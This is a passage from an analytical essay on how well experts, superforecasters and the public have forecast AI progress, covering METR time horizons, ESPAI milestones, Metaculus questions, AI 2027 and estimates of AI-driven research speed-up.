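where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is always shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the two figures were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The first is about 5.5 times the second.

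When LEAP's panelists made their forecasts in the spring of 2026, they saw a starting horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. To reach the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by December, the horizon would have had to double about every seven months, almost exactly the long-run pace of 210 days that ryan_greenblatt (2025) had calculated the previous summer in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The experts may or may not have based their forecasts on that trend.

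The trend had already sped up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. METR updated its measurements again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

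Faisal does not give the success rate. If "a working week" means 40 hours at 50% success, and the curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and author Ramez Naam (2026) used a general index of AI's abilities to estimate METR horizons, which gives a second rough figure, about 9 hours, for OpenAI's model.

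Both figures are extrapolations, but either would put AI close to eight hours, well past the 3.4 hours forecast for December. The median expert didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, the median superforecaster until 2028 and the median member of the public until 2037.

The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If those times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tests include longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates.

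The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters were extending a trend that included the easier range, which could have led them to expect too much. But AI's 80% time horizon grew more than sevenfold between August 2025 and May 2026, mostly in the harder range.

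Even people who follow these measurements closely were too cautious. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the November figure does mean 40 hours at 50% success, it falls at the edge of Cotra's original range, so the January forecast was reasonable but unlucky.

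### Milestones from the surveys of AI researchers

ESPAI respondents have forecast individual milestones since 2016, and a few of these have clear outcomes. Each date is the year by which respondents gave the milestone a 50% chance of being feasible.

| Milestone | Asked | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | About 2020 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
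| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Still too slow in 2026 |
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | About 2026 | GPT-4 got the top mark in an American history exam that includes essays, March 2023 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 |

The useful measure is how far each event fell from its forecast date. The Brier score doesn't help here because a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens. The poker milestone came at about the forecast date, and the essay milestone came three years early. The mathematical problem milestone came about 24 years early, only three years after respondents made the forecast.

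Laundry folding is more than four years behind the 2016 respondents' forecast. Epoch AI found that robots folded simple clothes quite reliably but far more slowly than a person. The respondents may have underestimated how hard it is to handle soft objects, a task that looks easy because people do it without thinking.

ESPAI's definition of feasibility makes a missed date harder to prove than an early success. A task is feasible if a machine has done it, but if none has, the reason may be that no well-funded lab has tried. This explanation is weak for laundry, which several robot companies have made one of their main demonstrations, but it could apply to many less popular tasks. Any count of ESPAI's hits and misses will therefore tend to include more tasks achieved early than late.

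### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best evidence of forecasts that overestimated the speed of AI progress comes from questions that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, worked out where each true value fell within the range that forecasters had thought possible. If the forecasters had no bias, the true values should fall evenly across that range, with about a tenth of them in the lowest tenth.

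Taken together, the answers passed this test, but errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

When the forecasters were too optimistic, the true value usually fell below their 10th percentile, not just below their median. In well-calibrated forecasts, four times as many true values should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

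Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI. One group of questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after. The results show that people can overestimate growth in AI-related measures, but the results are weak evidence about adoption today.

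Some forecasts of AI's abilities have also been too fast. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. By August, commenters in tdo's thread had noticed that AI was behind the scenario. The scenario had AI scoring 85% that month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, but the best model scored about 75%. One of the scenario's curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but it was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

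Greenblatt had also seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. But models reached eight hours about six months later, in February 2026, while LEAP's forecasts for mathematics and coding were years too slow. On benchmarks, people who expected too much progress have so far made smaller errors than people who expected too little.

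That isn't true of physical work, as the laundry milestone and some robot makers' forecasts for humanoids show. Company leaders' forecasts about software have a mixed record.

Fewer forecasts about jobs, investment and regulation can be checked so far. LEAP's forecasts of white-collar employment, global AI investment and whether governments will restrict the release of an AI system run to 2030. Until then, nobody can tell whether experts have overestimated AI's effect on the economy, as XPT's participants overestimated carbon capture. The record contains many more forecasts about benchmarks than about jobs or laws because benchmark results are clear and available within months. An overall tally of AI forecasts will therefore make experts look more consistently cautious than they may prove to be.

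### Whom to trust on long-run risk

The institute divided XPT participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the first results did not give the guidance many people had hoped for on which participants to believe about extinction.

A real link could still exist. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and this noise weakens any correlation:

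observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk were 0.25, but skill accounted for only 30% of the variation in scores, the observed correlation would be about 0.14. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant, so the study would miss this link slightly more than half the time. The participants' scores were also very close together, which leaves little difference in accuracy to compare with their estimates of risk.

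So far, the 38 questions give no good reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 or the experts' 3%. The superforecasters' general record doesn't settle it, since they did no better than the experts on these questions. The experts did better on AI benchmarks, but that could be because they tend to expect more of their own field, which could also explain their high estimate of the danger.

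Results in 2030 may help show whether superforecasters or experts are better at forecasting AI, but much more if AI advances quickly than if it doesn't. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, someone who trusted the two groups equally should favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, that person should favour the superforecasters by only about 52 to 48, because superforecasters gave that outcome a 99% chance and experts 91%.

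### From benchmarks to AGI and catastrophe

If experts underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, they may also put AGI too late, but it's unclear by how much. In the spring of 2026, the median LEAP forecast was that AI would take about four years to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success, and it may have needed only about half a year. The median forecast for AGI was 24 years, assuming it arrives this century. Subtracting the same three and a half years would move the date from 2050 to about 2046. If AGI instead takes an eighth of the expected time, as the tasks may have, it would arrive in 2029. The record of forecasts doesn't show whether either correction is right.

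The case for a large correction is that AI may already be speeding up its own development. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, their group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November at under 4%.

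Lifland and colleagues, who run the project that published AI 2027, now think that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their surprise is informative because they already expected very fast progress. But METR's figure is an estimate with a wide range, and a speed-up of 1.3 times would have been much less surprising.

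Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion from data on work inside AI companies. On tasks that staff gave to AI, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 at OpenAI. The METR-style estimates for the same companies' models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. By this measure, the original AI 2027 scenario's forecast was more than 100 times too high, although the scenario had been too cautious about how soon AI would speed up research.

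A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tests, AI would close the gap in about a year and a half. But Naam finds that horizons on real work have grown far more slowly at OpenAI, so closing the gap could take much longer.

Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks that staff hand over, AI has to succeed at 94% of the rest to meet the 80% standard (0.80 ÷ 0.85). If more than 20% are impossible, no system could meet it. Measuring how often skilled people succeed at the same tasks would show how much of the gap comes from AI's limits rather than from impossible tasks.

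Other tests also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate how close AI is to doing people's jobs. METR's usual tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, which is rarely true of tasks at work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from a year earlier, when every model was clearly below it.

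In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI abilities, met the standard it expects of its employees. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

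The experts' benchmark forecasts were still too low, but these results weaken the argument that AGI must be equally close. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system to beat strong professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, including the parts that depend on judgment. The more AGI depends on those parts, the less forecasters should change its expected date because of surprising progress in mathematics or coding.

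An AI system's score on a mathematics test is even weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. XPT's superforecasters were far less worried than the AI experts even when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. They disagreed mostly about what would happen afterwards.
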